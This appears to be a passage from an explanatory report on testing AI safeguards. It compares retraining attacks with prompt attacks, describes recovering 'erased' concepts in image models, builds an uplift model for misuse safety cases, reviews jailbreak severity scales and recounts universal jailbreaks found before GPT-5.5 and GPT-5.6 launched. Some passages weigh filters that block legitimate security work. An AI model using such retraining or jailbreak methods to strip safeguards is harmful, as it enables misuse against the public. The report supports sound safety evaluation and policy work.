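| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting shows how misleading prompt tests can be for an open-weight release. The best prompt attack added two points, while the best alteration to the model added 40. Retraining never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The TAR model held up better, but it conversed so poorly that few people would want it. Its 36% is not an upper limit, since Qi and colleagues' attacks, which ran for 1,000 steps, recovered far more.

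On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of harmful retraining did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack whose details most of the team didn't know. Retraining matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This is encouraging, but an attack beat the supposed ceiling on five of the 65 models, so it isn't a real ceiling. The 65 models also aren't fully independent, because they all come from one parent model and nearly all are snapshots from eight training processes. In a smaller test on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, retraining again tended to do better than prompts, but there was no clear evidence that models more vulnerable to one were more vulnerable to the other.

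For a hosted model, the estimate may be too conservative to settle a decision. A developer who treated representation rerouting as 66% vulnerable would be planning for an attack far stronger than any prompt in the study. Retraining, like an attack on the model's activations, is more informative when it fails to bring out anything harmful than when it succeeds. For an open-weight model, retraining directly tests a real threat, because attackers can retrain the model themselves.

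### Leaving the knowledge out

Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a classifier in the final phase of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

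The filtered models substantially resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers over 10,000 steps. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

A useful control was to retrain the models on ordinary encyclopedia text instead. That text can't teach a model much about pathogens, so a model that then scores higher on the biology questions probably already had the knowledge. Scores quickly recovered in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal processing of harmful material, but the filtered models didn't improve.

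The 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per processor. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think the main constraint will be good data. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material may be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes. But they don't know how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. The 305 million tokens used in the attacks were only about 0.06% of the amount used to train the models, so an attacker with more money could use much more.

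A more basic weakness of filtering is that an attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it could answer questions about it almost as well as an unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, unless the attacker also retrained the model. No combination of defences they tested withstood both attacks together. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many facts.

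The results come from small models that were never trained to hold a conversation, and from multiple-choice questions, which can be a poor measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biology set, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Filtering also seems to work better for precise technical knowledge than for general tendencies, since models trained without toxic text aren't reliably harder to make toxic.

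### A release decision: gpt-oss

OpenAI used worst-case retraining before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They tried to make a nearly finished version of the larger model as dangerous as possible using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks.

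A short round of training that rewarded compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, with little loss of general ability. For biology, the team also taught the model to search the web and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, the team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology results show why the refusal rate was the wrong measure. The release version scored zero on one set of questions about the stages of making a biological threat because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human experts' baseline of 20% on those questions, but it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

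Wallace and colleagues made two comparisons with the retrained model. One was with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had placed below its "High" level of capability. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. In biology, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three, and the two were about equal on tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never scored higher than o3. Training on the puzzles barely helped, mostly because the model failed at general skills such as managing its time. It had not been refusing these tests before the training.

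The other group was the open-weight models already available: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest at biology. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. But on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its retraining. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already public but would not advance that capability significantly. It says this conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

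The study also gives a reason to be careful about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had the full amount. This doesn't conflict with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all of the relevant text. But a developer can't claim much protection merely for having filtered some of the data.

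### Is "already available" a fair comparison?

If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding this one doesn't keep those capabilities from them. Because a developer can't recall open weights, OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how the model's capabilities differed from those of models people could already download.

The comparison was uneven because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This makes their conclusion more cautious, since retraining the rivals would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. A comparison without any retraining would have been much easier to abuse, because a developer could make its own model look harmless just by training it to refuse.

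The attack may also have been too weak. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and nobody put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Later attackers will have better methods and data to use on the same weights. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the cyber results, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries might be practical on a private copy of the software, but would be risky against a live system that someone is watching.

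Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful to an attacker, because the scores leave out factors such as how often a model makes things up and how easy it is to run or retrain.

The most serious objection is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the best model before it, every developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but the public ends up with a model that scores 30 points higher. A careless release by one company also lowers the standard for all the others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. The comparison with o3 partly addressed absolute risk, because it related gpt-oss to a level that OpenAI had defined in advance. Without such a limit, the comparison with available models can justify almost any release, provided each increase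 is small enough.

### "Erased" images

Image generators have had the same problem for longer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, guided by a text prompt. Before publishing such a model, developers can alter it to "erase" a concept, such as a particular artist's style. The usual evidence of success is that prompts naming the concept no longer produce it.

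*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined all seven concept erasure methods published for Stable Diffusion models by September 2023. Using only the parts of each erased model, it searched for new inputs that would bring back the erased concept. It found signs that the methods worked like input filters, breaking the connection between the word and the picture but leaving the model able to draw the picture. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that attacks still recover supposedly erased concepts from newer models.

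In one white-box test, *M-ErasureBench* (2025) took pictures containing an erased concept, worked backwards to the noise from which the model would have produced them, and started the erased model from that noise. With an empty text prompt, the concept reappeared more than 92% of the time for every erasure method tested. In the black-box version, it still reappeared more often than with ordinary text prompts.

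The 92% probably overstates what an attacker gains, because the attacker starts with a picture of what the model is supposed to have forgotten. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a model that had been made to forget churches. The model could also reproduce a church photograph whose pieces the researchers had shuffled. They worry that this reflects hidden knowledge of churches, but it may just mean that a good diffusion model can reproduce almost any picture from the right starting noise.

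*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored erased concepts by retraining models on example images, and concluded that erasure had mostly suppressed the concepts rather than removed them. But the same technique can teach a model a face it has never seen, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the concept was still there. A good control would compare how quickly the erased model relearns the concept with how quickly a model that never saw it learns it. The distinction matters less when deciding whether to publish the weights, because a user who can restore the concept with little retraining can generate it whether or not it was still in the model.

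Erasing a concept more thoroughly can damage the rest of the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found a tension between resisting adversarial prompts and avoiding this damage. Similarly, TAR removed knowledge of biology along with knowledge of weapons.

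## How is a success rate turned into an estimate of harm?

The bank's testers got an off-topic answer in 7% of their attempts. If the answer is a limerick, the bank loses a little computing time, but if it is another customer's account number, the bank has to shut the chatbot down that afternoon. The rate is 7% either way, so the bank needs other information to estimate the harm.

Published success rates for dangerous requests also don't measure harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model from November 2026, at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. These similar rates don't imply that the two risks are about equal.

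The harm from a successful attack depends partly on what it yields. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, rather than by the jailbreak technique. The same jailbreak does more damage if the model can read customer records or run software. Harm also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic gains an attacker little, according to Tom's Hardware, because black-market services already sell such attacks.

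An attack takes longer when the harm requires more forbidden answers. Suppose it takes five hours on average to get one. A harm that needs one answer takes the attacker five hours, and a harm that needs a hundred takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, unless one jailbreak works for all of them. The expected harm also grows with the number of people who try, and shrinks if the developer notices the misuse and fixes the vulnerability before they finish.

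### The claims in a misuse safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these factors in one calculation for a hypothetical developer and model.

A developer doesn't always need such a calculation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a simpler "inability" safety case, which argues that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues assume that this argument has failed, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

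- The only way the assistant could raise the risk that much is by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that pathway will stay below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

The second claim depends on the red-team results. To support it, the developer has to show that its tests put a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead, that this bound is currently below T, and that the developer would correct a dangerous deployment within a month of noticing the problem.

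A novice here is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument therefore doesn't cover the criminal groups and mid-tier states in OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity. A developer worried about them would need a separate case, with more skilled testers and different estimates throughout.

### How red-team effort enters the model

Clymer and colleagues measure the time it takes to get past the safeguards, not the share of attempts that succeed.

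1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of the red team tries to get these requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards.
3. The developer plots a curve for each member, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards.
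4. The testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to a member's total whenever the system would have banned that person. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

A tester who knows how long an attempt takes can use the attack success rate to estimate how long an attacker needs to get an answer. If 2% of independent attempts succeed and each takes six minutes, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average, or five hours.

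The next part, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts hours into expected damage:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here R is the expected damage per year, a is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long people try before giving up. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the harm that the release adds.

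Safeguards enter the formula by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice would make Q useful requests per week to an unprotected assistant, so that r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) weeks, then

p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q ).

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some novices will have given up by then, so the average chance of success falls.

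If evading the safeguards takes long enough, the formula can give the novice a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it. A real attacker would stop using the assistant, so the calculated chance of success should never be lower than the chance with other tools alone.

### Which inputs rest on judgement

The red team measures only one of the quantities in the formula directly.

| Input | Where the developer gets it |
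|---|---|
| Hours needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team tests, extended to longer periods |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods that testers can't use |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and requests per week | Expert estimates based on tests of the model's capabilities |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert estimate |
| Attempts per year, how long people persist, and damage per success | Expert estimates |
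| Whether the test requests represent the real pathway | Expert assessment |

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For example, the model assumes that novices need a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from extra ones. A developer can set that number high enough to cover the busiest stage of the work.

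The assumption about the number of attempts is harder to fix. The formula uses the same number with and without the assistant, but a helpful assistant might lead more people to try. Using the higher number in both cases still understates the added harm, because it counts the extra people as if they would have tried without the assistant.

### Tracking the risk after release

A test before release can't show how many people will look for jailbreaks afterwards or what they will share. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing for as long as the assistant is available. Its members can search social media for new techniques and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. The developer puts the new results into the uplift model. If the forecast approaches T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

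A simulation of the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working completely, tests whether a month is fast enough. In this example, the risk crosses the threshold only after three months, because novices need a long time to finish what they have started. The developer's one month is well within the three months.

The paper describes the month as arbitrary and says it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, a problem it leaves open. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. The month starts only when the developer learns about the jailbreak.

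### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A developer wants to release an assistant that could help novices cause a certain kind of disaster. The developer will release it if doing so adds less than $100 million a year in expected damage.

Experts estimate that ten people a year make a serious attempt, that each works on it 40 hours a week for 20 weeks, and that a successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage. Each week of work adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.1 points with an unprotected one. A novice needs eight answers a week.

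The red team made 1,000 independent attempts of six minutes each, and 20 succeeded. At that 2% rate, an answer takes five hours on average, so eight answers take 40 hours. The safeguards therefore double the time an attacker needs, and 20 weeks of work with them achieve what ten weeks would without them. An attacker's chance of success is 10 × 0.1%, or 1%, with the assistant, compared with 20 × 0.02%, or 0.4%, without it. The release raises that chance by 0.6 percentage points for each of ten people, which comes to $60 million a year in expected harm, and the developer can go ahead.

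The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Added damage per year | Release? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | Yes |
| Success rate of 1.2%, the bottom of its 95% interval | $35 million | Yes |
| Success rate of 3.1%, the top of its 95% interval | $82 million | Yes |
| Other tools become twice as helpful to novices | $20 million | Yes |
| 20 people a year try instead of ten | $120 million | No |
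| The assistant tempts five more people a year to try | $110 million | No |
| A universal jailbreak stays public all year | $160 million | No |

The decision here depends on how many people try, and the uncertainty in the measured success rate doesn't affect it. The decision reverses at 17 attempts a year, and experts' estimates of something so rare and secret could easily differ by more than that. Another 10,000 red-team attempts would narrow the interval around the 2% success rate but wouldn't help estimate how many people will try.

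The estimate also depends on how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks. If a universal jailbreak is public for one month of the year, the added damage rises from $60 million to about $68 million. If it stays public for five months, the added damage passes $100 million. This developer might learn more from timing its repairs than from measuring the success rate again.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

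A company that must respond quickly to a new jailbreak has no time to build an uplift model, but it can use a severity scale to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Software companies have long ranked security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks on CVSS.

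Anthropic published a draft of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain**, the advantage over existing tools, gets the top score for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
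- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has kept confidential, scores zero.

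Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise if the scores seem to understate the danger but can't lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

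Expected harm is a probability multiplied by an amount of damage. Adding scores is equivalent to this multiplication if each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic "in spirit", and no data yet show whether a point of discoverability adds as much to expected harm as a point of capability gain.

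Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, to show how capability gain depends on the date. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. If a jailbreak does the same today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0, published in November 2026, is similar. It also covers only cybersecurity, and it scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just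 because it is easy to find. The Forum stresses that a zero means only that ordinary security practice should deal with the problem, not that the jailbreak is harmless. It invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

As Tom's Hardware describes the capability score, a zero means that the jailbreak gives an attacker no more than existing tools do, and a three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Because the description of a three doesn't mention existing tools, it would fit a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards from a model only slightly better than those tools, although the attacker would gain very little. The final version of the score would be more useful if it compared the jailbroken model with existing tools at both ends.

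0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on the shares of AI companies and models affected, how many subjects the technique works on, and the quality of the output. This may suit a programme that collects reports about many companies' models, but the score has no term for capability gain, so it can be high even if every answer is already available in a library.

### What counts as universal?

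Both frameworks treat breadth as a matter of degree, while testers usually report whether a jailbreak met their own definition of universal. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) uses a looser definition than FAR.AI does, although Gleave runs FAR.AI.

| Definition | Requests it must work on | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Any question | The same as without safeguards |
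| FAR.AI | More than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain | Good enough for a judge to count a success |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | A wide variety of harmful requests, consistently | Not stated |
| OpenAI's outside red teams for GPT-5.6, at first | "Multiple examples" | Any forbidden output |

Clymer and colleagues also require the technique to be automatic or trivial for a person to apply. Suppose a jailbreak works on 60% of cybersecurity requests and gives answers half as useful as the unprotected model's. OpenAI's red teams could have reported it as a candidate, but FAR.AI and Clymer and colleagues would not count it as a universal jailbreak.

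The right threshold depends on the harm. If an attack needs ten answers and a technique has an independent 75% chance of getting each one, it gets all ten only about 6% of the time. But an attacker can reword the two or three requests that failed or look up those answers elsewhere, so a technique that misses the threshold may be nearly as useful as one that meets it. This matters little in the safety case, because the red team's curves include every request that a tester gets answered, using any mix of techniques.

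### Objections to scoring by capability gain

If a jailbreak's severity score depends on what other tools can do, the score falls as other models improve, even when the jailbroken model's behavior hasn't changed. A company could leave a jailbreak unfixed, and its score would still drop to zero once competitors' models caught up.

Anthropic replies that blocking what everyone can already do mostly hurts defenders. If many available models can find a certain flaw, Anthropic argues, Fable 5 should be allowed to find it too, so that someone can repair it. This argument is good when applied to finding software flaws, because defenders need the same information as attackers. It is much weaker when applied to writing ransomware, which has little defensive use and which Anthropic's filters are meant to block anyway.

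A score based on capability gain leaves out the total expected damage. In the invented example, when other tools became twice as helpful, the damage added by the release fell from $60 million to $20 million a year, but the total expected damage with the assistant available stayed at $100 million. The added damage fell only because the damage expected without the assistant had risen. A company could report both the added and the total damage, or score each jailbreak a second time against the tools that existed on a fixed date.

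The baseline can also be circular. Tom's Hardware counts other language models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers can take a request refused by one model to another. So if two equally capable models are both easy to jailbreak, each developer can truthfully say that its own model's failure adds no danger, because the attacker could have used the other model. Yet fixing both models would reduce the danger. A scale could avoid this problem by excluding from the baseline any capability that attackers get only by jailbreaking another hosted model.

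Another objection is that developers grade their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often use unpublished criteria and have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that developers dispute severity with FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, and decide for themselves when to make repairs. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, so Gleave has seen this firsthand, but he also has an interest in how the system changes.

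Anthropic's rule that a company may raise the calculated level but never lower it offers some protection, but not if the company gives low scores to begin with. A shared scale makes such scores easier to challenge, but it doesn't make the scorers independent. The Forum also depends on the industry. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a subcommittee hearing that it is an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

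Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. If a company overrules the assessor, its leaders should have to approve the decision, and it should appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that grades reports, warns every affected company and publishes how long each takes to fix its models. There is a precedent in CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. But an outside grader would still need some of the company's private information, such as what the model can do without safeguards.

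Several narrow attacks can together achieve as much as a broad one. Suppose an attack has ten steps and an attacker knows five techniques, each of which works for a different two steps. Each technique gets a low score for breadth, so a company that ranks its repairs by score may leave all five until last. Anthropic's draft allows a company to raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. This works if someone keeps a list of those findings and checks each new one against it. When the techniques work on different companies' models, no single company can keep a complete list, so the companies have a good reason to share reports.

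### The price of robustness

A developer can usually lower the attack success rate by blocking more requests. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around what it wants to stop, where its filters also block requests that are probably harmless. This margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The filters block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic can better recognise these professionals. They also block much of the low-risk work that Anthropic would generally prefer to allow, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

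As with judges, a filter's false alarms outnumber its correct blocks when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would let through about 9,000 of those legitimate requests.

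Some public rankings now measure both kinds of error. The leaderboard for *FORTRESS* shows over-refusal beside risk, but ranks the models by risk alone. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including when users try common jailbreaks. A combined index discourages blanket refusal, but it weights the two errors in a fixed ratio, and a hospital and a games company would choose different ratios.

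Whoever decides on release can set that rate by comparing costs. In the invented example, suppose a wider safety margin halves the success rate from 2% to 1%. The added damage falls from $60 million to about $27 million a year, a saving of about $33 million. If the wider margin also blocks another five million legitimate requests a year, it is worthwhile only if each blocked request costs its user less than about $6.70 on average. A blocked request for help with a crossword surely costs less than that. But a network administrator who needed to find a flaw before an attacker did could lose many thousands of dollars, and some of that loss would be the kind of harm the filter was supposed to prevent.

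## What do release rules ask for, and how were real releases decided?

Developers have published rules for deciding whether to release their most capable models, and governments have added their own guidance. The main documents all call for evidence that safeguards can withstand attack, but none sets a maximum attack success rate.

### The rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from what a model could do without safeguards and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. A High model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical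 model also needs safeguards during development. The framework roughly quantifies severe harm in deaths and money but doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed. Staff describe the safeguards and tests in an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have the most specific robustness standard among the company rules. Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help, meaning help much more useful than what other tools offered. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies on regular risk reports in which the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

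Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. When a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case. The model can become generally available once an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and their safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and retraining. They also need independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The developer makes the initial judgement and reports it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises compliance.

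The AI Security Institute (AISI) published non-binding principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. A developer following them states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, collects evidence that they achieve it, plans how to test the safeguards again after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

| Document | Evidence of robustness | Who judges it | Numerical limit on attack success |
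|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Tests showing that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | An internal advisory group, then the company's leaders | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Risk reports; until February 2026, also a stated standard for red-teaming | The company's leaders | None |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | Safeguard tests as part of a safety case | An internal governance body | None |
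| Code of Practice, safety chapter (EU) | Safeguards that hold up under attack, usually with outside evaluation | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | None in common; developers set their own criteria |
| Principles for safeguard evaluation (AISI) | Red-teaming and other evidence, matched to the developer's stated requirements | The developer, ideally with outside assessors | None; developers set their own requirements |

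There are good reasons not to write a number into the rules. A 1% limit on attack success would be very strict if it applied to the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within 10,000 tries, but lenient if it applied to single attempts, because a persistent attacker can keep trying. Unless the rule also fixed the unit of measurement, the attacker's access and budget, and the judge, a developer could pass by choosing an easy test.

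But without a numerical threshold, no result automatically counts as a failure. If testers find a universal jailbreak, the developer can repair it and release the model, or hold the model back for another month, and either choice may comply with the rules. The rules therefore leave most of the decision to the people who apply them, and four releases in 2026 show how those people used the evidence.

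### GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 was quite capable of cyberattacks when OpenAI released it in the spring of 2026. In AISI's tests, it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the institute also attacked the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden output on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model takes many steps by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check whether the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

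OpenAI released the model without that check. Its evidence about the final version came from other outside testers, who had also looked for jailbreaks during development. The launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from their campaigns. In biology, persistent experts could make the model itself fail, but the separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the finished system blocked those too. The Safety Advisory Group found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

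These results are evidence that the repairs worked on the attacks the other testers had found. In its account of the institute's test, OpenAI gives no success rate for the institute's own jailbreak on the final version and no reason for launching before the institute could try again. The original attack took hours, so a repeat would probably have taken days rather than months.

The larger problem is that even if the repair had been verified, the institute could have looked for a different jailbreak. If the updates had made the next one ten times as hard to find, finding it would have taken 60 hours, or about a week and a half of one expert's time. That might deter a hobbyist, but it would be a small obstacle for the criminal groups and mid-tier states in OpenAI's threat model.

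OpenAI had other reasons to think the risk was acceptable. It could restrict or close accounts that repeatedly asked for dangerous help, and it reserved some of the model's most sensitive cyber abilities for verified professionals. It also asked a group of advisers where the safeguards might get in the way of legitimate work. The advisers wanted researchers to still be able to look for flaws in their own software, open-source software and laboratory systems. OpenAI hasn't made public how much each reason counted in the decision, but none of them depends on how often a jailbreak succeeds.

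### GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 much more heavily, using more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated searches. Four private organisations began attacking the system on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI made the models broadly available on 9 July, after a limited preview.

AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and after each one OpenAI changed the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks every time, often within hours. Its testers could see more of the safeguards than a customer can, but the jailbreaks were serious. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. An attacker with one of these jailbreaks would therefore have had something close to the unprotected model.

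By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported. Neither organization expected these to be the last, so the case for release had to be that the risk was low enough even if someone found another.

Part of that case concerns the models' capabilities. OpenAI placed all three GPT-5.6 models at the High level for cybersecurity, below Critical. In its tests, the two more capable models could find vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits, but could not on their own carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. If those tests are right, an attacker who fully jailbroke GPT-5.6 would still have a lot of work to do.

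This is reassuring about attacks on banks or power grids, but OpenAI's threat model also includes moderately skilled people with few resources who attack large numbers of poorly defended systems. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made significant gains at finding and exploiting flaws in such systems. These attackers could copy a universal jailbreak even if they can't find one themselves.

OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put obstacles all along the way. It says that if each of the many turns in a serious cyberattack needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would grow exponentially.

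Whether they would depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns, and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards on each turn. If one failure ends the attack, perhaps because OpenAI closes the account, the attack succeeds only about one time in 200. If the attacker can rephrase the request and continue, the 50 turns take about 56 attempts on average, so the safeguards barely slow the attack. The exponential difficulty therefore comes mostly from bans and other lasting consequences rather than from individual refusals. A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further, because the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each turn. The institute had found jailbreaks that worked through long tasks.

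OpenAI also argues that it can deal with new jailbreaks after release, because it continues the automated search while the model is in use and has a team ready to respond. It thinks broad access currently gives defenders an advantage, which may shrink as models get better at attacking. That would be a reason to release this model soon, but also to be more careful with the next one.

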